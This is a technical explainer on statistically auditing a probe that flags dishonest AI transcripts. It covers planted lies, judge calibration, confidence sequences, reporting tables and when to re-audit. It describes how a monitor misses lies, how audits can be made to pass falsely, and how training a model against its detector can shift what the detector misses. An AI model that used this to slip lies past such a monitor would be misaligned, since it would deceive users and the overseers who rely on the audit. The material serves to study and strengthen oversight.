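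Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's extension covers the number of missed lies but not recall. A bound on recall also needs a lower bound on the number of lies the probe caught, and honest transcripts mislabelled as lies inflate that count. Suppose staff labelled 10,000 flagged transcripts as lies in the invented month, but 1,000 of them were honest. Staff would have mislabelled only 1% of the honest flagged transcripts. But with 2,500 missed lies, the miss rate would be 2,500 ÷ 11,500, or 22%, and the auditor's claim of "at most 20%" would be false. The auditor needs either a lower bound on staff's specificity on the flagged transcripts or a careful second reading of the transcripts they labelled as lies.

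### Measuring sensitivity with planted lies

Naturally occurring lies are too rare to use for measuring the labeller's sensitivity. Mohl and colleagues recommend using about 100 confirmed positives, which would give a lower bound of about 78% for a labeller whose true sensitivity is 85%. At an elusion rate of 0.02%, an auditor would have to read about 500,000 unflagged transcripts to encounter 100 lies.

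Auditors can instead measure the labellers' sensitivity with planted lies, which are known lies mixed unmarked into the sample. They remove the planted lies before estimating the missed count. The labellers have to find at least 87 of 100 planted lies to show with 95% confidence that their sensitivity is at least 80%.

That test can be wrong by chance, and that chance of error counts towards the 5% allowed for the whole audit. If the auditor allows 1% for the plants and 4% for the sample, the labellers have to find at least 90 of the 100 plants, and the auditor has to read about 15,900 transcripts instead of 14,800.

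The planted examples should go through the whole procedure, including the labelling form and the second reading. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the language model behind the quality gate wrote notes about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes described problems with the order or its confirmation. But the scoring form had no category for such problems, and the model recorded 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The gate did not use those scores, and it passed every conversation. A test of only whether the model could detect a defect would have greatly overstated the gate's sensitivity.

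Planted examples that are easy to detect also overstate sensitivity. Mohl and colleagues created artificial examples in which an agent had access to the solution. When they told the agent to reveal this access, for example by announcing it, the two scanners almost always flagged the transcript. On 298 ordinary transcripts, the scanners found only 47% and 53% of the cases human reviewers identified.

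The same gap would matter in an honesty audit. Suppose labellers find 95% of the planted lies but only 50% of the real ones, and report no lies in a sample of 14,800. If the correction divides by 95%, the upper bound on the probe's miss rate is 17%. Dividing by the true 50% raises it to 29%.

A similar problem arises when a test set consists mainly of cases an automated labeller has already flagged. Mohl and colleagues deliberately checked a larger share of flagged transcripts than of unflagged ones. Their GPT-5.4 scanner for ambiguous answer formats found 14 of the 20 cases that reviewers confirmed, or 70%. After they weighted each transcript to correct for its chance of selection, the estimated sensitivity was 25%, with a 95% interval from 13% to 51%. The weighted estimate was lower because each case the scanner missed represented many more transcripts than each case it found.

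Good plants should therefore match the unflagged pool in length, product and type of task, as well as scoring below the probe's threshold. Some should require the labeller to compare distant parts of a conversation, as when a final report contradicts a tool result from forty messages earlier. Zhang and colleagues found that their gate did best on defects visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic, and worst on those that depended on the whole conversation.

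Adding 100 plants to 14,800 transcripts also raises the share of lies from about 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 145, which may make labellers more attentive. This does not bias the audit, because the same labellers read the real sample at the same time. But the auditor should not apply the sensitivity measured with plants to a later audit without them. That measurement also does not cover kinds of lie that nobody knows how to recognise, because the auditor cannot plant them.

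### Planning figures from benchmark transcripts

Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many transcripts it takes to show that a particular kind of violation is rare in a benchmark. They assumed that people check every apparent violation, so no false alarms remain. If human reviewers who catch 80% of violations find none in about 75 transcripts, they can rule out a violation rate above 5%. A scanner that catches half of violations would have to find none in about 120.

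These figures follow from the formula for a sample without finds. A random transcript gets a positive label with probability p × Se, so the number required is:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p × Se)

With p at 5%, this gives 59 transcripts for a perfect reviewer, 74 for a sensitivity of 80% and 119 for 50%. All three agree with the published figures. For a stricter limit of 2.5%, Mohl and colleagues say more than 199 transcripts are needed at 50% sensitivity and more than 99 at 100%, but the formula gives 239 and 119. Halving the permitted rate should roughly double the sample, yet the published numbers rise by only about two thirds. They match a limit of 3%, so the researchers may have used that value instead. A review with a 2.5% limit should use the formula's larger numbers.

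Even the larger numbers are far too small for an honesty audit. In the invented month, an elusion rate of 5% would mean 495,000 missed lies and a miss rate of 98%. Benchmark developers can accept a 5% limit because they want to know whether a flaw affects many of the results. They do not compare the violations with a small number already caught.

### Human labels or a calibrated judge

A language model could read far more transcripts than people can. Human labellers would then only need to measure its error rates, and the auditor would correct its count with the Rogan–Gladen formula. Choi and colleagues compared this approach with having people label a simple random sample. They calculated how many human labels each one needs for the same precision, assuming that the judge model reads so many transcripts that chance in its own sample no longer matters:

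label efficiency = p(1 − p)(Se + Sp − 1)² ÷ [p√(Se(1 − Se)) + (1 − p)√(Sp(1 − Sp))]²

A value above 1 means that using the judge takes fewer human labels than direct labelling. A value of 0.25 means that calibrating the judge takes four times as many human labels as direct labelling.

Eight models judged whether one another's answers were correct, which gave 56 pairs of a judge and a judged model on each of two benchmarks. Label efficiency exceeded 1 for only six pairs on the text benchmark MMLU-Pro, and for none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. The highest was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but its label efficiency was only 0.25. GPT-5.5 answers about 80% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepts most of its answers will look accurate even if it recognises few of the wrong ones.

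Those pair counts do not apply directly to honesty audits, because the benchmarks have answer keys and both correct and incorrect answers are common in them. The same formula still applies, but it gives a lower label efficiency when lies are rare. With an elusion rate of 0.02%, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%, label efficiency is about 0.13, so using the judge would take about eight times as many human labels as a direct audit. The judge would save labels only if it wrongly flagged fewer than about 1 in 8,000 honest transcripts.

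The comparison also leaves out the work of finding calibration examples. To match the precision of 10,000 direct labels, the auditor would need about 79,000 calibration transcripts, including about 200 known lies. Finding 200 lies in the unflagged pool would mean reading about a million transcripts. Taking them from a test set would be much less work, but could overstate the judge's sensitivity, as planted lies that are easy to spot can.

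### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a judge with human labels without calculating the judge's sensitivity or specificity. Human labellers and the judge both read a random sample of the unflagged pool, and the judge alone reads a much larger one. In the form that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives, the estimate is:

p = H + λ × (J_large − J_small)

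Here H is the share of the smaller sample that humans label dishonest, J_small is the share of that sample that the judge labels dishonest, and J_large is the share of the larger sample that the judge labels dishonest. The weight λ sets how much the judge influences the estimate, and at λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels. For any weight fixed in advance, the judge's mistakes cancel out on average because it makes them at the same rate in both samples.

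Suppose human labellers find two lies in 10,000 transcripts. The judge classifies 12 of those transcripts as dishonest, and 1,160 of another million. With λ = 1, the estimated elusion rate is 0.02% + (0.116% − 0.12%) = 0.016%, or about 1,600 missed lies in 10 million unflagged transcripts.

A weight of 1 is a poor choice here, because the judge's false alarms add more noise than its correct detections remove. For a judge with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, a weight of 1 would make the variance about five times as large as with human labels alone. The best weight is about 0.14, which reduces the variance by 11%. If the judge had a specificity of 99.99%, the best weight would cut the variance almost in half, so 10,000 human labels would give the same precision as nearly 20,000 without the judge.

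The auditor should set the weight from earlier audits, because a sample with two lies provides very little information about what the weight should be. Choi and colleagues cite work showing that estimating the weight from few labels can add considerable uncertainty. The human labels also have to come from the current month's pool. An auditor using the Rogan–Gladen correction can in principle reuse an old calibration, but only if the judge still makes mistakes at the same rates.

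Putting the transcripts that the judge calls dishonest in their own stratum can save more labels, although the judge then has to read the entire pool. In the invented month, a judge with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would call about 11,500 of the 9,900,000 unflagged transcripts dishonest. Human labellers could read all of those, plus 10,000 random transcripts from the rest. If the labellers made no mistakes, the standard error of the missed count would be about 630, compared with about 960 if they read 21,500 transcripts chosen at random from the whole pool.

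All three approaches estimate the share of transcripts that people would call dishonest. Choi and colleagues point out that calibrating a judge on imperfect human labels compares it with the labellers, not with the truth. If the labellers find 80% of lies and raise no false alarms, an estimate of 0.016% corresponds to a true elusion rate of 0.02%. The auditor therefore needs to measure the labellers' sensitivity and divide the estimate by it.

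## Reporting the result and repeating the audit

An audit's upper bound depends on numbers that only the auditor and the developer know, such as the size of the unflagged pool and the number of planted lies the labellers found. The report should include enough of these numbers for a reader to recalculate the bound. A developer who audits every month also needs rules for combining the results and for changing the probe between audits.

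### What the report should contain

Suppose the auditor reads a simple random sample of 3,000 unflagged transcripts from the invented month. The labellers find no lies in the sample, cannot decide about one transcript, and catch 91 of 100 planted lies. The report would then contain the following.

| Item | Entry for the invented month |
|---|---|
| Pool | 10,000,000 transcripts, 100,000 flagged and 9,900,000 unflagged, no exclusions |
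| Probe | Model version, probe version, threshold, and any second model that can overrule the probe |
| Definition and unit | Knowing falsehoods, counted by whole transcript |
| Sampling plan | Simple random sample of 3,000, with the seed, the stopping rule and the date of the plan |
| Missing transcripts | None |
| Labels by stratum | One stratum: 0 dishonest, 2,999 not dishonest, 1 undecidable |
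| Labelling errors | 91 of 100 planted lies found, plus a log of every label that changed |
| Caught lies | 10,000, from a reading of all flagged transcripts |
| Result | Upper bounds on the missed count and miss rate, confidence level, method of calculation |

If the auditor sampled score bands at different rates, the report needs to give each band's size, the number of outputs labeled and the number of misses found. The typical Neyman sample described earlier contained 15 lies among 10,000 labeled outputs. A reader who saw only those totals would estimate 14,850 missed lies, but the correct calculation gives about 1,290.

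The log of changed labels comes from legal practice. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, recommend that reviewers first label the sample without knowing how the system classified each document. They then see the system's decisions, reconsider every disagreement and log any label they change. In an honesty audit, this second step could bias the result, because the only disagreements in the unflagged sample are apparent misses, and reconsidering them can lower the missed count but never raise it. With the log, a reader can recalculate the result from the original labels.

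Disclosing the basic numbers has a legal precedent. In *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* (2023), Favro, the court official in the patent case discussed earlier, describes an order that gave the plaintiff ten days after handing over its search results to disclose the size of the rejected pool, the size of the sample and the number of documents produced from the sample. The plaintiff reported a rejected pool of 590,706 documents and a sample of 2,397, from which it produced two.

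These disclosures exposed a problem with the pool's reported size. The plaintiff had given it as 590,800 three months earlier and gave it as 662,502 three months later, without explaining the changes. Favro used the 662,502 figure to estimate 530 missed documents. The size reported with the sample, which was 71,796 lower, gives about 490. If the additional documents joined the pool after the sample was drawn, the sample could not have included any of them.

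The three numbers were still not enough to judge the search. They did not show that the plaintiff had exported two employees' entire mailboxes, although the court had asked for only about four years of email. They also left out the number of relevant documents already found. Recall would be about 10% if that number included only the 54 documents the plaintiff had produced from the repeated search, but about 80% if it also included the more than 2,000 documents produced late in response to the wider set of searches.

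### One sound statement and two unsound ones

A sound summary for the invented month could read:

> The probe flagged 100,000 of the month's 10,000,000 transcripts, and staff found knowing falsehoods in 10,000 of those. The auditor drew 3,000 of the 9,900,000 unflagged transcripts at random. Labellers found no knowing falsehoods but could not decide about one transcript. With 95% confidence, the probe missed at most 13,300 dishonest transcripts (a miss rate of at most 57%) if that transcript is honest, and at most 20,700 (67%) if it is dishonest. These bounds assume that the labellers recognise real lies at least as often as planted ones. The result applies only to this month, this model version and this threshold.

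These limits are higher than the 9,900 missed lies and 50% miss rate calculated earlier for a clean sample of 3,000, because they allow for labelling mistakes. With the same split of the risk as in the earlier example (4% for the sample and 1% for the planted lies), finding 91 of 100 plants shows a sensitivity of at least 80%. The first limit is therefore:

9,900,000 × (1 − 0.04^(1/3,000)) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 13,300

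Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari offer a model statement that also gives the share of items selected for review, here 1%. The share matters because a probe could miss nothing simply by flagging everything. They point out that readers can compare a reported bound with any target, even one they choose afterwards. This audit would therefore be enough for a reader who can accept a miss rate of 70%, but not for one who needs a rate of 20%.

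An audit that finds no missed lies does not show that the probe misses nothing. If the probe had missed 1,980 lies, an elusion rate of 0.02%, a sample of 3,000 would still contain none of them 55% of the time.

At least 99.8% of unflagged transcripts are honest, but this doesn't mean the probe catches at least 99.8% of lies. Concluding that would confuse the elusion rate (the share of unflagged transcripts that are dishonest) with the miss rate (the share of lies the probe doesn't flag). Ahmadia and colleagues warn against the same mistake with an example in which about 0.67% of the rejected documents are relevant, yet recall is about 67% and could be as low as 41%. In the invented month, a 0.2% elusion rate would mean 19,800 missed lies, almost twice as many as the probe caught.

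### Combining the results of several months

Each bound covers only the traffic the auditor sampled from, so a clean audit in March does not show what the probe missed in April, when users may have given the model different tasks.

Suppose the auditor reads 3,000 transcripts in each of four months like the one in the invented example and finds no lies. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume from here on that the labellers make no mistakes. Treating the 12,000 labels as one sample gives an upper bound of about 9,900 missed lies over the four months, or about 2,500 per month on average. The average miss rate is then at most 20%, well below the 50% upper bound from a single month.

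But all 9,900 could be in the same month. That month's sample would still be clean about 5% of the time, so its miss rate could be as high as 50%. Pooling the labels makes the average more precise without improving the bound for the worst month.

The pooled calculation also requires the auditor to sample each month in proportion to its traffic. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest instead treating each period as a stratum with its own bound and dividing the risk of error among the periods, which allows any sample sizes. With the 5% risk split equally over four clean months, the bounds add up to about 57,800 missed lies, almost six times the pooled figure.

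If a developer publishes a separate 95% statement each month, and each independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the probability that all twelve in a year are true is 0.95^12, or about 54%. To be 95% confident in the whole year's statements, the developer can allow each one a risk of 5% ÷ 12, or about 0.42%. Keeping the same monthly bound would then take about 5,500 clean labels per month instead of 3,000.

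### Noticing that the probe has got worse

Monthly audits of 3,000 labels are also poor at detecting change. Suppose the elusion rate doubles from 0.02% to 0.04%, so the number of missed lies rises from 1,980 to 3,960. If the probe still catches 10,000 lies, its miss rate rises from 17% to 28%, but the expected number of lies in a sample of 3,000 rises only from 0.6 to 1.2.

The auditor can set an alarm that goes off when a month's sample contains unusually many lies. The next table shows the lowest alarm level that keeps the chance of a false alarm to about 5% per month or less.

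| Labels per month | Lies needed for an alarm | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of noticing the doubling that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3 | 2% | 12% |
| 12,000 | 6 | 4% | 35% |
| 45,300 | 15 | 4% | 80% |
| 78,600 | 23 | 5% | 95% |

An auditor would therefore need about 45,000 labels, 15 times as many as in the 3,000-label audit, to have an 80% chance of noticing the doubling within the month. This assumes the auditor already knows that the old rate was 0.02%. Without that knowledge, comparing two months would take roughly 90,000 labels in each.

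A sample of 3,000 has an 80% chance of triggering the alarm only if the elusion rate rises about sevenfold, to 0.14%. It can still help catch a sudden failure, such as a software update that disconnects the probe from the right layer of the model.

The missed count rises when the model lies more often, even if the probe has not changed. After an alarm, the auditor should therefore look at the caught and missed counts together.

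### Changing the probe after an audit

As explained earlier, a developer who uses an audit's labels to improve the probe cannot also use them to certify the new version.

Suppose the probe missed 19,800 lies and the sample of 3,000 contains six of them. The developer retrains the probe on those six. The new version flags all six but only a tenth of the other missed lies, so about 17,800 remain. When the developer scores the old sample again, it contains no unflagged lies, and the usual formula gives an upper bound of about 9,900 missed lies, far below the true number. A 95% upper bound should be too low at most 5% of the time, but this one would be too low almost every time the developer retrained the probe this way.

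Moving the threshold causes a similar problem. If the audit finds three lies and the developer lowers the threshold just enough to flag all three, the sample will contain no missed lies, but on average a quarter of the lies the probe originally missed score lower than all three and would still go unflagged. The upper bound also loses its guarantee unless the plan already listed the possible thresholds and the order of testing them, as in the method described earlier.

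The simplest remedy is to draw a fresh random sample. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend this in legal review when a team has looked at its test documents while developing the classifier. They also advise repeating the validation after any attempt to fix a problem. The old labels can still help train the probe and plan the next audit, and the old bound still applies to the old probe for the month the auditor sampled.

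If a developer keeps trying until one audit passes, a probe that fails the target can pass by chance, even with fresh samples each time. A probe that barely fails the target has up to a 5% chance of passing each audit. Over five attempts, the chance of at least one pass rises to as much as about 23%.

The auditor can prevent this by dividing the error probability among the attempts in advance. For example, the first audit could have a 2.5% risk of error and the second 1.25%, halving each time so that the total never exceeds 5%. To establish an elusion rate of at most 0.1%, the first three audits would then need about 3,700, 4,400 and 5,100 clean labels. The developer should also report every attempt, including the failures.

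### Bounds that stay valid under continuous checking

The auditor may also want to check the results during labelling and stop as soon as they are good enough, but the ordinary bound does not allow this. Suppose the target is an elusion rate of at most 0.1%. The auditor stops if the first 3,000 transcripts contain no lies. Otherwise the auditor keeps reading, and stops if there is at most one lie in the first 4,700 transcripts, two in 6,300, three in 7,800 or four in 9,200. Each check on its own would have a 5% risk of error, but a probe with an elusion rate just above the target has about a 12% chance of passing at least one of the five.

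A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It is a series of ranges, one after each label, that all contain the true value at the same time with a stated probability. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, show how to calculate one for the number of items of a given kind in a finite pool. For an honesty audit, it would work as follows:

1. Before the audit, the auditor gives every possible missed count a weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
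2. After each label, the auditor updates the weights with Bayes' rule, so counts that fit the labels better gain weight.
3. The range consists of every count whose weight is still more than one-twentieth of its starting value.

The chance that the true count ever falls outside the range is at most 5%, no matter how often the auditor looks or why they stop. This holds even if the starting weights were badly wrong, although good weights make the range narrower. In an example with 1,000 red and green balls, 650 of them green, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas could conclude after 61 draws that most were green.

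They suggest equal starting weights for someone with no idea of the answer, but equal weights give a loose upper bound when lies are rare. After 3,000 clean labels in the invented month, that bound is about 36,200 missed lies. Weights that favour low counts, with an average of one lie per 3,000 transcripts, give about 12,200, not much more than the 9,900 from a fixed sample. With those weights, the auditor could rule out more than 10,000 missed lies after about 3,800 labels if none were lies, or 6,300 if one was. A fixed plan would need about 3,000 labels in the first case and 4,700 in the second, but the auditor would have to choose between the two sample sizes beforehand.

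A related method can detect change over many months. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the elusion rate is above 0.02%. Each lie doubles the stake, and each honest transcript multiplies it by about 0.9998. If the rate never exceeds 0.02%, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5% (Ville's inequality). The auditor can therefore check the stake after every label and raise an alarm if it reaches 20. Five lies within the first 2,300 labels would be enough to trigger the alarm.

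If the elusion rate doubled at the start, this alarm would take roughly 40,000 labels on average to go off, or more than a year at 3,000 per month. The stake also shrinks during good months, so a later change would take longer to detect. Betting lets the auditor add up weak evidence safely, but 3,000 labels are still less informative than 45,300.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) compares bounds of this kind with the normal approximation, using a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%. Both methods stayed within that limit when checked once, but under continuous checking the normal approximation soon exceeded it and the betting method did not. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) runs a separate test for each candidate threshold and marks a threshold as unreliable once there is enough evidence against it.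 A developer could use this to decide when to revisit an honesty probe's threshold, but would still need labels from the unflagged pool.

### When to run an extra audit

Some changes should prompt an audit before the next scheduled one. Ahmadia and colleagues name three for document classifiers based on language models: new instructions for what counts as relevant, an updated model, and a substantially different set of documents. These changes have close equivalents for an honesty probe.

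| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| New model version | Audit the new version's traffic separately |
| New probe, threshold or second model | Draw a fresh sample under the new settings |
| New product, language or type of task | Sample the new traffic as its own stratum |
| Sudden change in flags, precision or probe scores | Check the software, then draw an extra sample |
| Report of an unflagged lie of an unfamiliar type | Search for similar lies and draw a fresh random sample |
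| New labellers or a new definition of dishonesty | Measure sensitivity again and relabel part of an old sample for comparison |

Hollinsworth and colleagues, in their work on preference learning, cite research indicating that training a model against its detector can change what the detector misses. A new model version therefore needs a new audit.

An extra audit can be much more informative if it covers only the affected traffic. Suppose a new product has 99,000 unflagged transcripts. If auditors label 3,000 of them and find no lies, the upper bound on the product's missed lies is about 97. Spreading 3,000 labels over the whole pool would cover only about 30 of the product's transcripts.

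After someone reports a lie that the probe did not flag, staff should not add the reported transcript to the new random sample. They should also leave out any similar lies they find by searching, because they did not select any of these transcripts at random.

Monitoring the probe's scores for changes requires no labels. But *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, the performance of such methods depended strongly on the type of change and how the system represents the data. A surge in fiction writing could shift the scores without adding any lies, while 9,900 additional lies with low scores would make up only 0.1% of the unflagged pool and probably go unnoticed. The developer should therefore keep to the regular audit schedule even when the scores look stable.
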